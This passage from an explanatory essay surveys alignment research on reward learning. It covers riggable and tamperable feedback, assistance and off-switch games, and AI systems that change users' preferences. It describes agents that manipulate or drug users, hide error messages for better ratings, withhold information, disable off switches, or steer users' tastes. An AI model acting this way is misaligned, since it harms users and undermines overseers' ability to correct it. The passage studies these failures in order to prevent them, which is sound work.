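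The second case is the most worrying. The standard agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but its objective does not change until it asks. So it avoids both parents and takes the money, which it values at half of 10, minus a penalty of 0.1 for the one move. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing, so the agent scores −0.1.

When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Its expected score is 5.2, but half the time the mother would have disagreed, and in those cases it brings back the wrong object and scores −0.3.

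These numbers illustrate the theory more than they test it, since the experimenters stipulated that the mother is right. If the father were the better judge, a default of asking the mother would lock in the wrong objective just as firmly, so the repair depends on choosing the right default. Armstrong and colleagues add that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an assistant's objective as they go along.

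Their appendix also offers a purely algebraic repair. Whenever an action would shift the average objective, this method adds a correction to the reward functions that cancels the shift. Suppose one action guarantees objective R, while another selects R or R′ by coin toss. With the first action as the default, the method replaces the two possible results of the coin toss with 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′, which average to R. The process is now unriggable, but half the time the second action gives the agent an objective that nobody intended, which rewards it for doing badly by R′.

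### Tampering with feedback

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) use causal diagrams to analyze the same problem. (A later version adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors.) They consider agents whose reward function keeps learning from a user's feedback. *Feedback tampering* occurs when the agent influences that feedback to get more reward, for example by manipulating the user into approving of its work or by preventing her from commenting. Everitt and Hutter distinguish this from rewriting the reward function's code and from feeding the function false inputs, as a robot might by gluing a picture in front of its camera.

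In a diagram, the danger appears as a path of arrows from the agent's action to the feedback and on to the reward. Everitt and Hutter refine the test by checking whether every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions. If so, the feedback is useful only as information, and the agent gains only by making it more informative. If some path bypasses those actions, the agent has a tampering incentive.

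Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to this incentive, though the two are not identical. The chess agent's swap directly changes its reward function and so affects its score. A diagram would show that path, but a check on the average objective would not detect it.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate feedback tampering in another small grid, where the intended task is to move diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent can get feedback from an expert, who values the objects correctly, or from a fool, who gives a point for either. An agent that treated all feedback as correct would do best to visit the fool, because it would then get a point for every rock too. Everitt and Hutter examine three ways to remove that incentive.

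The simplest approach is for the agent to judge its plans by its *present* reward function and to plan as if feedback will never change it. When feedback does arrive, the agent updates the function and plans again. Because its plans ignore future feedback, it has no incentive to influence that feedback. One drawback is that the agent may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then having to remove them after a correction. Another is that the agent is indifferent to correction, so it has no reason to repair a broken feedback channel.

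The "as if" in this method is essential. Suppose the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks, and a user standing on its route would correct that function. An agent that uses its current reward function but foresees the correction will avoid the user, because it would stop collecting rocks once corrected. An agent that ignores the effect of the correction will walk past the user, be corrected, and go on to gather diamonds.

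In the second method, the agent treats the true objective as a hidden fact and feedback as evidence about it. This makes the process uninfluenceable, and Everitt and Hutter place the assistance game in this group. Such an agent can foresee that it may learn more, so it has reason to keep the feedback channel working and to avoid steps that are hard to undo. But designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible objective in each situation. The agent cannot learn this from experience alone, because it never observes the true objective. If the designers give the fool as much credibility as the expert, the agent may consult both and average their answers. It may also disregard a genuine correction if that correction is uninformative under its model. Even an agent with a correct model gains from more information, which it could get by interrogating someone against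 her will.

The third method is counterfactual. Everitt and Hutter's safe default policy explores only the left half of the grid, where the expert is the only person the agent can meet. The agent predicts what feedback it would have received there and pursues the objective that this feedback implies. Nobody needs to specify how far to trust the fool, because the default policy never reaches him. The same method can work for question-answering systems if designers randomise whether anyone reads an answer. However, it requires a default policy that is actually safe and a causal model good enough to predict feedback that nobody gave. Everitt and Hutter expect the computation to be about as demanding as full Bayesian reasoning.

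At the employment office, the default might be to hand each applicant a neutral leaflet. The adviser would then serve the preference the applicant would have formed by reading it, and could not gain by talking her into A. But suppose the adviser tells her during the real interview that B has just lost its tutor, and she changes her mind for that reason. The leaflet did not mention the tutor, so her better-informed preference would not count. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge the general problem that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. They suggest combining all three methods and letting them vote on, or veto, each other's plans.

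Later proposals change how the agent collects and uses approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action a person evaluates from the action the agent carries out, so an action that corrupts the feedback earns no credit for doing so. The guarantee covers a particular class of corruption, and the method also worked in complex simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible.

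*MONA* (2025) trains an agent so that each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of that step. Its central theorem is that the agent has a control incentive over the current state and current rewards but not over later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. An adviser trained this way would gain nothing by influencing an applicant over several meetings so that she approves more readily at the last one. It could still gain by winning her approval at the current step if she were also its overseer.

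### A fixed objective and a changeable person

Protecting the learning process does not always protect people, for example when several people each have an assistant. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes two people who want different mixtures of two vaccines, each with an AI that learns what its user prefers. One AI can gain by poisoning the other user, because without her feedback her assistant never learns to make the vaccines she wants. The paper proposes having each AI assume that people's values are similar, which makes the other user's choices worth observing. That protection fades as the AI becomes certain of its own user's preferences, and the assumption may be false.

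A more basic gap is that, even with one person and one machine, an agent whose learning process is uninfluenceable can still gain by manipulating the person. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward function that measures how much the person teaching the agent smiles. If the agent is certain from the start that this is its objective, and nothing it does can change that, the learning process is uninfluenceable. The agent still gains by injecting the person with a drug that makes her smile. The commenter argues that a useful safety condition would have to represent the person's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment and restrict the agent's incentives to influence that state of mind.

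## When a correct model of a fixed objective removes the incentive

The agent that earns reward for smiles cannot change its objective, but that objective counts a sign of satisfaction instead of what the person wants. The defence of assistance games needs a separate premise to exclude such cases. In full, it rests on four:

1. The person's objective is a fact that nothing in the game changes.
2. The machine treats her behaviour as evidence about that fact.
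3. The machine has a correct model of how her behaviour arises, including how she behaves under pressure.
4. The machine's score depends on her true objective, and not on her feedback or the machine's own estimate.

If all four hold, the machine can learn what she wants but gains nothing by trying to steer what it learns.

### Why pressure gains nothing

Let θ be her objective, as before, and let b be the behaviour that the machine observes when it follows a policy π. Each possible b leads to some posterior for θ. The average of these posteriors, weighted by how likely each b is, equals the prior:

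Σ<sub>b</sub> P(b | π) × P(θ | b, π) = Σ<sub>b</sub> P(θ, b | π) = P(θ)

The first step finds the joint probability of the behaviour and θ by multiplying the probability of the behaviour by the probability of θ given that behaviour. The second sums this over everything she might do. The result doesn't depend on the policy, because her objective was fixed before the machine acted. The learning process is therefore unriggable, as Armstrong and colleagues define the term.

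Suppose the employment office's adviser starts with a probability of 0.5 that an applicant prefers course A. Applicants who are asked a neutral question name the course they prefer nine times out of ten. The posterior for A is therefore 0.9 if she says "A" and 0.1 if she says "B". The two answers are equally likely, so the average posterior is still 0.5.

Under pressure, every applicant says "A", whatever she prefers. An adviser with a correct model therefore learns nothing from the answer. By Bayes' rule, its probability that she prefers A is still (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

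Pressure also makes the adviser's offer worth less on average. Let A be worth 10 to an applicant who prefers A, and B worth 6 to one who prefers B, with the wrong course worth nothing. After a pressured answer, the adviser's best offer is A, which is worth 5 on average. After a neutral question, it can offer the course she names, which is worth 9 when she says "A" and 5.4 when she says "B", or 7.2 on average. A correct adviser would therefore choose the neutral question, even though it is easier to please people with A.

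### Predicting an answer and interpreting it

Now suppose the adviser wrongly treats a pressured answer as 90 per cent reliable, like a neutral one. When the answer is "A", its probability for A rises to 0.9 and it estimates the value of offering A at 9, although the true average is still 5.

Whether the adviser would apply pressure on purpose depends on how it predicts answers. If it predicts with the same mistaken model, it expects half of all pressured applicants to say "B". It then values pressure at 7.2, the same as a neutral question, and has no reason to prefer either. But if it correctly predicts that everyone it pressures will say "A", and still treats the answer as 90 per cent reliable, it values pressure more than a neutral question.

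| Adviser's model of pressured answers | Expected value of a neutral question | Expected value of pressure | True value of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong for both prediction and interpretation | 7.2 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Right for prediction, wrong for interpretation | 7.2 | 9 | 5 |

In this example, deliberate steering requires a mismatch between the model that predicts answers and the model that interprets them. Developers could easily create this mismatch by accident, because a network trained on transcripts would learn that pressured applicants say "A", but the developers would still have to supply the rule for interpreting that answer.

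Trial-and-error training can exploit the mistake even without that mismatch. Planning gives the adviser in the middle row no reason to use pressure, but its developers might reinforce the conversations that end with the highest *estimated* satisfaction. A pressured conversation scores 9 every time and a neutral one averages 7.2, so training would gradually favour pressure. This breaks the premise about scoring. If the developers could score conversations by what applicants truly wanted, pressure would score 5 and training would make it less likely.

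The office can detect this mistake by randomly assigning applicants to the two kinds of conversation, provided that the conversations do not change anyone's preference. If the adviser's average belief in A is 0.5 after neutral questions but 0.9 after pressure, the adviser must be misinterpreting at least one kind of answer, though the comparison does not show which.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a more technical example of how the score can change what an assistant does. An assistant tries to install software on a remote computer and succeeds half the time. It can first switch on a log that shows the person whether the installation worked. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on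 average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares her payoff therefore switches on the log, even though she will then see its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where earlier work found an incentive to hide error messages to get better ratings.

### How accurate the model has to be

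Theoretical work often assumes that the machine starts with a correct model of the person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, initially represents a person's choices as a utility function plus random noise. It assumes that the person and the machine both know the parameters of this model, though no one has them for a real applicant.

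Evidence is mixed on how much errors in the model of the person matter. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in that model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But in its experiments across several human biases and environments, the reward error fell consistently as the model came closer to real behaviour. That is encouraging for a machine that watches people passively. An assistant that chooses its own actions may do worse, because it can end up favouring situations in which its model is wrong, as the adviser in the table's last row does.

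A common error is to assume that people already know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated a robot helping someone who is still finding out, like a gambler trying a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot in almost every case. Modelling the learning usually helped, even when the model was slightly wrong. A robot trained with a simple learner, one that mostly repeats its best option so far and sometimes tries another at random, helped all the imperfect learners in the test. Another trained robot made performance worse in every case.

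More data will not necessarily fix a bad model. Hadfield-Menell shows that if a robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot can indefinitely keep taking worse actions than it should. He also finds that a person and a robot who treat her actions purely as a code can learn as well as possible together, but can perform arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her messages differently from how she encodes them.

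*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the need to model a person's reward function by having the assistant increase her empowerment, which is roughly her ability to affect what happens next.

Russell expects a machine that is unsure what people want to let them switch it off. Rohin Shah discusses two objections to this in his *Alignment Newsletter*, alongside a summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Ryan Carey argues that a machine with an incorrect belief about the person's reward may not obey an instruction to shut down. He says a shutdown button should not depend on that belief being correct, because it is a last resort for when everything else has failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the uncertainty is temporary, and that once the machine has learned all it can, it will maximise its best estimate of what people want and may disable its off switch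 like any other machine with a known objective.

Shah replies that both objections hold only if the machine's belief is wrong. A machine that had correctly learned everything there is to learn would already know that people dislike being killed. According to Shah, Russell answers that the machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones when the simple ones fail to explain the evidence. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may need too much computation.

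Russell's answer helps when the machine hasn't considered the right objective, but not when it misinterprets what people tell it. The mistaken adviser never ruled out B. It gave both courses a probability of 0.5 but misinterpreted an "A" given under pressure. To correct that error, it would also need to be unsure how people answer under pressure and have evidence that could change its interpretation, such as the comparison with neutral questions. Shah says that a model connecting preferences to behaviour "sounds extremely hard to get completely right". He thinks people might correct mistakes as they appear, because an uncertain machine accepts shutdown, but he is not convinced that this would be enough.

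### When the assistant knows something the person does not

Even an assistant with a correct model and the right score may bypass the person it serves. The standard setting for studying this is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot can take an action, shut itself down, or wait and let the person decide. The action is worth *u* to her, and shutting down is worth 0. If she knows *u* and chooses rationally, waiting always yields the larger of *u* and 0, so the robot has no reason to bypass her. Shah points out that the game ends as soon as the person decides. In a longer game, a robot might disable the switch, do something harmless while it watched her, and act once it had learned more.

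Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

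| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. This plan is worth 1 overall. They do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style. She can then infer from its waiting that the code is new-style and refuse on version 1.0, which makes the plan worth 1.75.

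Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't. But in cases between that one and the example, giving her more information does not reliably make the assistant defer more. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. A limited message channel can also reduce deference.

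Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant might interfere with what the person sees, by which they mean giving her less information when an otherwise equivalent action would give her more.

The first is to pass on something the assistant knows. A person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant can tell which are compatible with her computer. If it cannot send her a message, its best plan is to hide the incompatible ones. Someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one, even though the shorter list looks less informative.

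The assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but only slightly about the brand of processor. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the slight preference. If she simply picks whichever she likes better, the assistant does best by making one of them *look* like a graphics machine. It then learns from her choice which type she prefers, and uses that when it later chooses a computer for her.

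The last reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model a person who picks each option with a probability proportional to e<sup>v</sup>, where v is its expected value to her, so she errs more often when the options are close in value. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the value of each setting. A short summary names only the better setting, so she values that setting at 4, the average. With the summary, she picks correctly 98 per cent of the time and gets about 3.93 on average. With the manual, she is almost always right when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average is then about 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the manual.

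Emmons and colleagues prove that communication removes the first two reasons, because some optimal plan involves no interference if each side can tell the other what it knows. They still expect interference to matter in practice, since messages take time and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. In their simulation with five products, when the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, in effect making the choice for her.

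None of these assistants steers its own estimate of what she wants, so the result about posteriors still holds. But each has an incentive to influence what she believes or does, because doing so raises their shared payoff. The assistant with the altered computer listing misleads her to serve her better. How acceptable this is depends on whether the payoff captures everything she cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that it may not, in which case bypassing her to maximise it could leave her worse off.

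### Preferences that vary, and preferences that respond

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. It lets the person's preferences differ from round to round, and as before, only she sees her current preferences. This seems at first to make the premise of a fixed objective less important.

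Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *regret*, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight for the same sequence of preferences. The target for their algorithms is 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of that best total. Over T rounds, the shortfall from this target grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>, or as √T if the two sides agree on a code beforehand. Both grow more slowly than T, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

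The guarantee allows preferences to change over time, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round, so that the assistant cannot influence it. For example, an applicant may prefer A on Monday and B on Tuesday, provided that nothing the adviser did on Monday contributed to the change.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that they cannot simply drop this condition. Suppose a person has one of three possible preferences in each round but only two signals to send the assistant, and the pair earns one point whenever the assistant identifies her preference. A fixed code chosen in hindsight to signal the two most common preferences would succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds. An adversary that picks each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can hold the pair to an average of half a point per round. The pair then falls short of the fixed code by at least one-sixth of a point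 per round, however long it plays.

A real person is not an adversary, and someone who grows fond of whatever she is used to may be easier to serve than someone whose preferences vary at random. But regret is measured against the preferences that actually occurred, so it would not show that the assistant had caused them to change. An adviser that made every applicant prefer A, and then gave them all A, could have almost no regret. In these algorithms, the assistant also sees the true reward after each round, which a real adviser could not do.

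A deeper objection is that people may not have a single objective to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that a utility function may fail to represent values that people cannot weigh against each other. An applicant torn between a secure job and an interesting one may have no exact amount of security she would give up for more interesting work, in which case an AI could not infer one from her behaviour.

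Russell's *Human Compatible*, as Shah summarises it, asks whether a machine should serve a person's current preferences even when it can predict that they will change. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* discusses a related question that Russell raises, whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B instead. The change seems to make things worse by her present standards, but people do sometimes want different preferences, as when a smoker wishes he did not enjoy cigarettes.

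Shah suggests that a machine could learn *meta-preferences*, which concern how a person is willing to have her preferences change. An applicant might be happy for facts about the job market to change her mind, but not for flattery to do so. The adviser could then treat her meta-preferences as the fixed objective and her preference between A and B as something that may properly change. The original defence would then apply to her meta-preferences, but only if the adviser inferred them correctly and could not change them too. A few weeks of flattery, for example, might change them so that she no longer objected to being flattered.

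## When the preferences themselves change

In an assistance game, the AI cannot change the person's objective, because the objective is fixed by assumption. In practice, AI already changes what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a short conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved people's moral judgements in the direction the researchers had chosen, and the change lasted.

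Preferences can also shift without any attempt at persuasion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who talked to an AI every day for a month. The share who preferred AI for personal conversations rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those the researchers asked to discuss personal topics, but hardly changed among those who kept to other topics.

### A reward function that can move

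Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such situations with a *Dynamic Reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states of the world, actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic version has a whole family of reward functions R<sub>θ</sub>, one for each state of mind θ that the person could be in. Here θ covers anything that affects how she judges events, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule becomes

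T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

the probability that action a, taken in world state s while she is in state of mind θ, leads to world state s′ and state of mind θ′. In the assistance game θ never moves. Here the machine's action can move it.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and seeing conspiracy theories at −100. A single exposure turns him into a believer, who values the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Each version of Bob also has a view about what should happen while he is the other version. The natural Bob does not want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them.

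Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A modeller could treat Bob's state of mind as part of the world and write a single large reward function that depends on it, but she would still have to decide which of Bob's preferences to use to score each step.

### Ten steps with a listener

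Suppose a music service plans ten steps ahead for one listener. Serving her present taste earns 0.6 a step, or 6.0 in all. The service could instead spend two steps playing music she likes less, at 0.3 a step, until her taste shifts to something easier to satisfy. The other eight steps then earn 0.9 each:

2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.8

By her original taste, the last eight steps are worth only 0.2 each:

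2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.2

A service that scores each step by the taste she has at that step gains 1.8 by changing her taste. She really enjoys the last eight steps more, so the service doesn't need to misread or fool her. A more accurate model of her would only help it plan the change.

The gain depends on how far ahead the service plans. Over H steps, shifting her taste earns 0.6 + 0.9(H − 2), while serving her current taste earns 0.6H. The two plans tie at four steps, and shifting earns more from five onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a person with two possible reward functions who cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

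Planning only one step ahead does not solve the problem either. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes the reader's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead keeps choosing it, while one with a longer horizon can account for the lost trust. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Which taste should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table below applies them to the listener under three assumptions: her taste would stay the same without the service, serving that taste does not change it, and she would get 0.4 a step if the service did nothing.

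| Objective | How it scores a plan | Result for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by her taste at that step | Shift her taste (7.8 against 6.0) |
| Final | Every step by the taste she ends up with | Shift it (at least 7.2 against 6.0, if the new taste dislikes nothing) |
| Initial | Every step by the taste she started with | Serve it (6.0 against 2.2) |
| Natural shifts | Each step by the taste she would have had without the service | Serve it (6.0 against 2.2) |
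| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but excluding any plan that changes how her taste develops | Serve it |
| Myopic | The next step only | Serve it (0.6 against 0.3) |
| Privileged | Every step by one taste that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Excludes any plan that is worse than doing nothing by some taste she could have, then picks one that no other remaining plan improves on | Don't shift it (2.2 against 4.0 by her original taste) |

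Most of the objectives protect this listener, but each fails in some other case. The final objective is the most permissive, because a person's earlier objections don't count once she has changed. A system optimizing it would turn Bob into a believer even if it planned only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training language models on people's feedback.

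Judging by a person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a believer when the designers measure his preferences, the best plan is to keep him one and reconvert him if he drifts away. The same objective can push someone away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant can motivate him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his initial preferences count.

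The natural-shifts objective fails in Derek's case too, because without the assistant he would have kept longing to be a poet. The constrained objective prevents influence, but in most of the examples it leaves the system no option but to do nothing. ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability, allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. No such influence exists for Bob, so the system leaves him alone.

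Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow influence people may not want or are too cautious to be useful. They built their examples to expose failures, so the examples show that each failure can happen, not how often it would. They also assume the designers know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. Real designers would know much less, but the examples suggest that learning more about people would not tell them which objective to choose.

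### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

A company could at least try to find out how a recommender will change people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this using ordinary records of what users saw and chose.

Those records don't contain preferences, so a neural network has to infer them. It takes in a user's history and produces a probability distribution over her current preferences. The researchers combine this with an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until the combination predicts her next choice well. To test a new recommender, they have it offer a menu to a simulated user. They then draw her choice from the model, add it to her history and repeat. Many such runs forecast how her preferences would change.

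The forecast needs to be compared with a person's "natural" preferences, ideally the ones she would develop if she could see all available content and fully control how her tastes evolved. Nobody has data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a recommender that picks at random. This removes the recommender's steering but not the catalogue's influence, since random picks from a catalogue of mostly pop music will be mostly pop music.

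The researchers then trained a recommender on the equally weighted sum of three scores: the value of the chosen items according to the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and her natural preferences. The simulated users drifted towards preferences that they expected to be easy to satisfy. The researchers made some preferences lead to more predictable choices, so that the recommender would benefit from steering users towards them.

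| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender led users to items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company would notice. The higher sum is less impressive than it looks because, of the three recommenders, only the penalised one was trained to maximise it.

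In a more useful test, the researchers trained both long-term recommenders on the learned model of users, without access to users' true preferences. The penalised recommender still did far better by those true preferences, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, about twice its true sum. The estimates ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much less harmful than it was. These results come from simulation, and Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways.

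### Removing the incentive without freezing the person

A penalty for leaving the baseline gives a system a reason to keep people near it, which the *path-specific objectives* of Farquhar and colleagues avoid. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part of the world, such as a person's taste, would develop after it. They then score every other action as if her taste had developed in that way:

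score of action a = U(a, Z<sub>ā</sub>)

Here U is the total reward, ā is the default action, and Z<sub>ā</sub> is the taste she would have had after the default. In a causal diagram, this removes the arrows from the action to her taste and keeps all the others.

If the default is to serve the listener's present taste, the service scores the shifting plan at 2.2 instead of 7.8 and rejects it. But it makes a new estimate at each decision, based on her taste at that time. So if a friend introduces her to the new music and she comes to love it, the service will play it. A service that judged everything by her initial taste would keep playing her old favourites.

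Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The long path earns 1. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short path. (Nothing in this small world lets it help them out.)

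They also tried the method on simulated readers who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. It slowed but did not stop the drift in the readers' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it repeatedly shows people the same topics.

Derek's assistant would still be a problem too. If the designers score its plans as if his longing would never fade, urging him to write looks like a good plan, and the score leaves out the side effect of his later misery. When effects last more than one step, the designers also cannot learn from experiments alone what a person's taste would have been after an action the system did not take. They need a simulator or extra assumptions about how people change.

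### Which changes are legitimate

Some researchers would prefer assistants not to try to influence people's values at all. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, deducts points from an assistant that pressures a user to give up a stated value or steers her more subtly, such as with counterarguments she did not ask for. It deducts even more for repeating a user's factual mistake as true. Under these rules, the employment office's adviser should tell an applicant that course B has lost its tutor, even if the news changes what she wants, but should not volunteer an argument that she cares too much about salary.

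An assistant that defers to a person's values can still hold her back if its record of them is old. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values have to adapt to changing social conditions while their assistants pull them towards the values they used to hold. If conditions drift steadily, a person's values settle at a distance behind them of

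(α + λ) / (λw) × the drift per step,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record of her values, and w is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. With the paper's default settings (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05), she lags by 40 steps' worth of drift. Without the assistant's pull she would lag by 20. Raising λ to 0.5 brings the lag down to 24, so an assistant that keeps its record up to date does much less harm.

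This doesn't show that real assistants have such an effect, because the pull towards the past is an assumption of the model. The model also assumes that each period has a best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary, but in their model a person who resists scores badly.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI will influence people and propose to limit how much. They compare the average state of a person's preferences under the system's policy π with the average under a baseline policy π<sub>0</sub>:

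Δ(t) = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

Here d is some measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over all steps must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose the listener's original taste is 0, the new one is 1, and the baseline leaves her at 0. The shifting plan moves her to 0.5 for one step and to 1 for the other nine, so her distances from the baseline add up to 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. A budget of 5 would rule out that plan, but it would let the service move her to 0.5 in the first step and keep her there.

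The formula has gaps. The cap limits how far she may be from the baseline at any step, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed, so the service could use the whole allowance in one jump. And because the formula compares averages, the service could push her hard in one direction or the other, chosen by coin toss, without changing the average.

A deeper objection is that every choice of baseline is a judgement about which changes are acceptable. For a tutoring system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor, because comparing him with a pupil who has no tutor would make ordinary teaching look like excessive influence. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention can preserve harm. For example, helping someone stop gambling when he is addicted uses up the budget, but leaving him alone does not. The random recommender and the default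 action in a path-specific objective involve the same kind of judgement.

Another approach is to rely on the person's own meta-preferences, as Shah suggests. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Diana is tired, scrolling on her sofa, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants the trainer to nudge her next time too, even though she knows she won't want it then. The states, actions and rewards in her case are the same as in Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but an objective computed only from these states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike. The cases differ in how each person changed and what they think about changing in that way, and the model includes neither.

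*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, tries to define that difference. It does not count a change of values as distorted if the user reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically hers, or if she had been wrong about the facts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that an AI should follow a change that comes from deliberation, and that designers therefore need to know what caused a change. These criteria are sensible for a person reading a conversation but harder to use as a training target, because a system that is good at changing people may also be good at making the change feel authentic.

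Kanwal and Tran's requirement of *reflective endorsement* has a similar weakness. It is met when a person's final preferences lead her to approve of what happened, as Bob the believer's do. They combine it with the influence budget and a rule against making the person's factual beliefs less accurate, which might have protected Bob, but again only with a suitable baseline.

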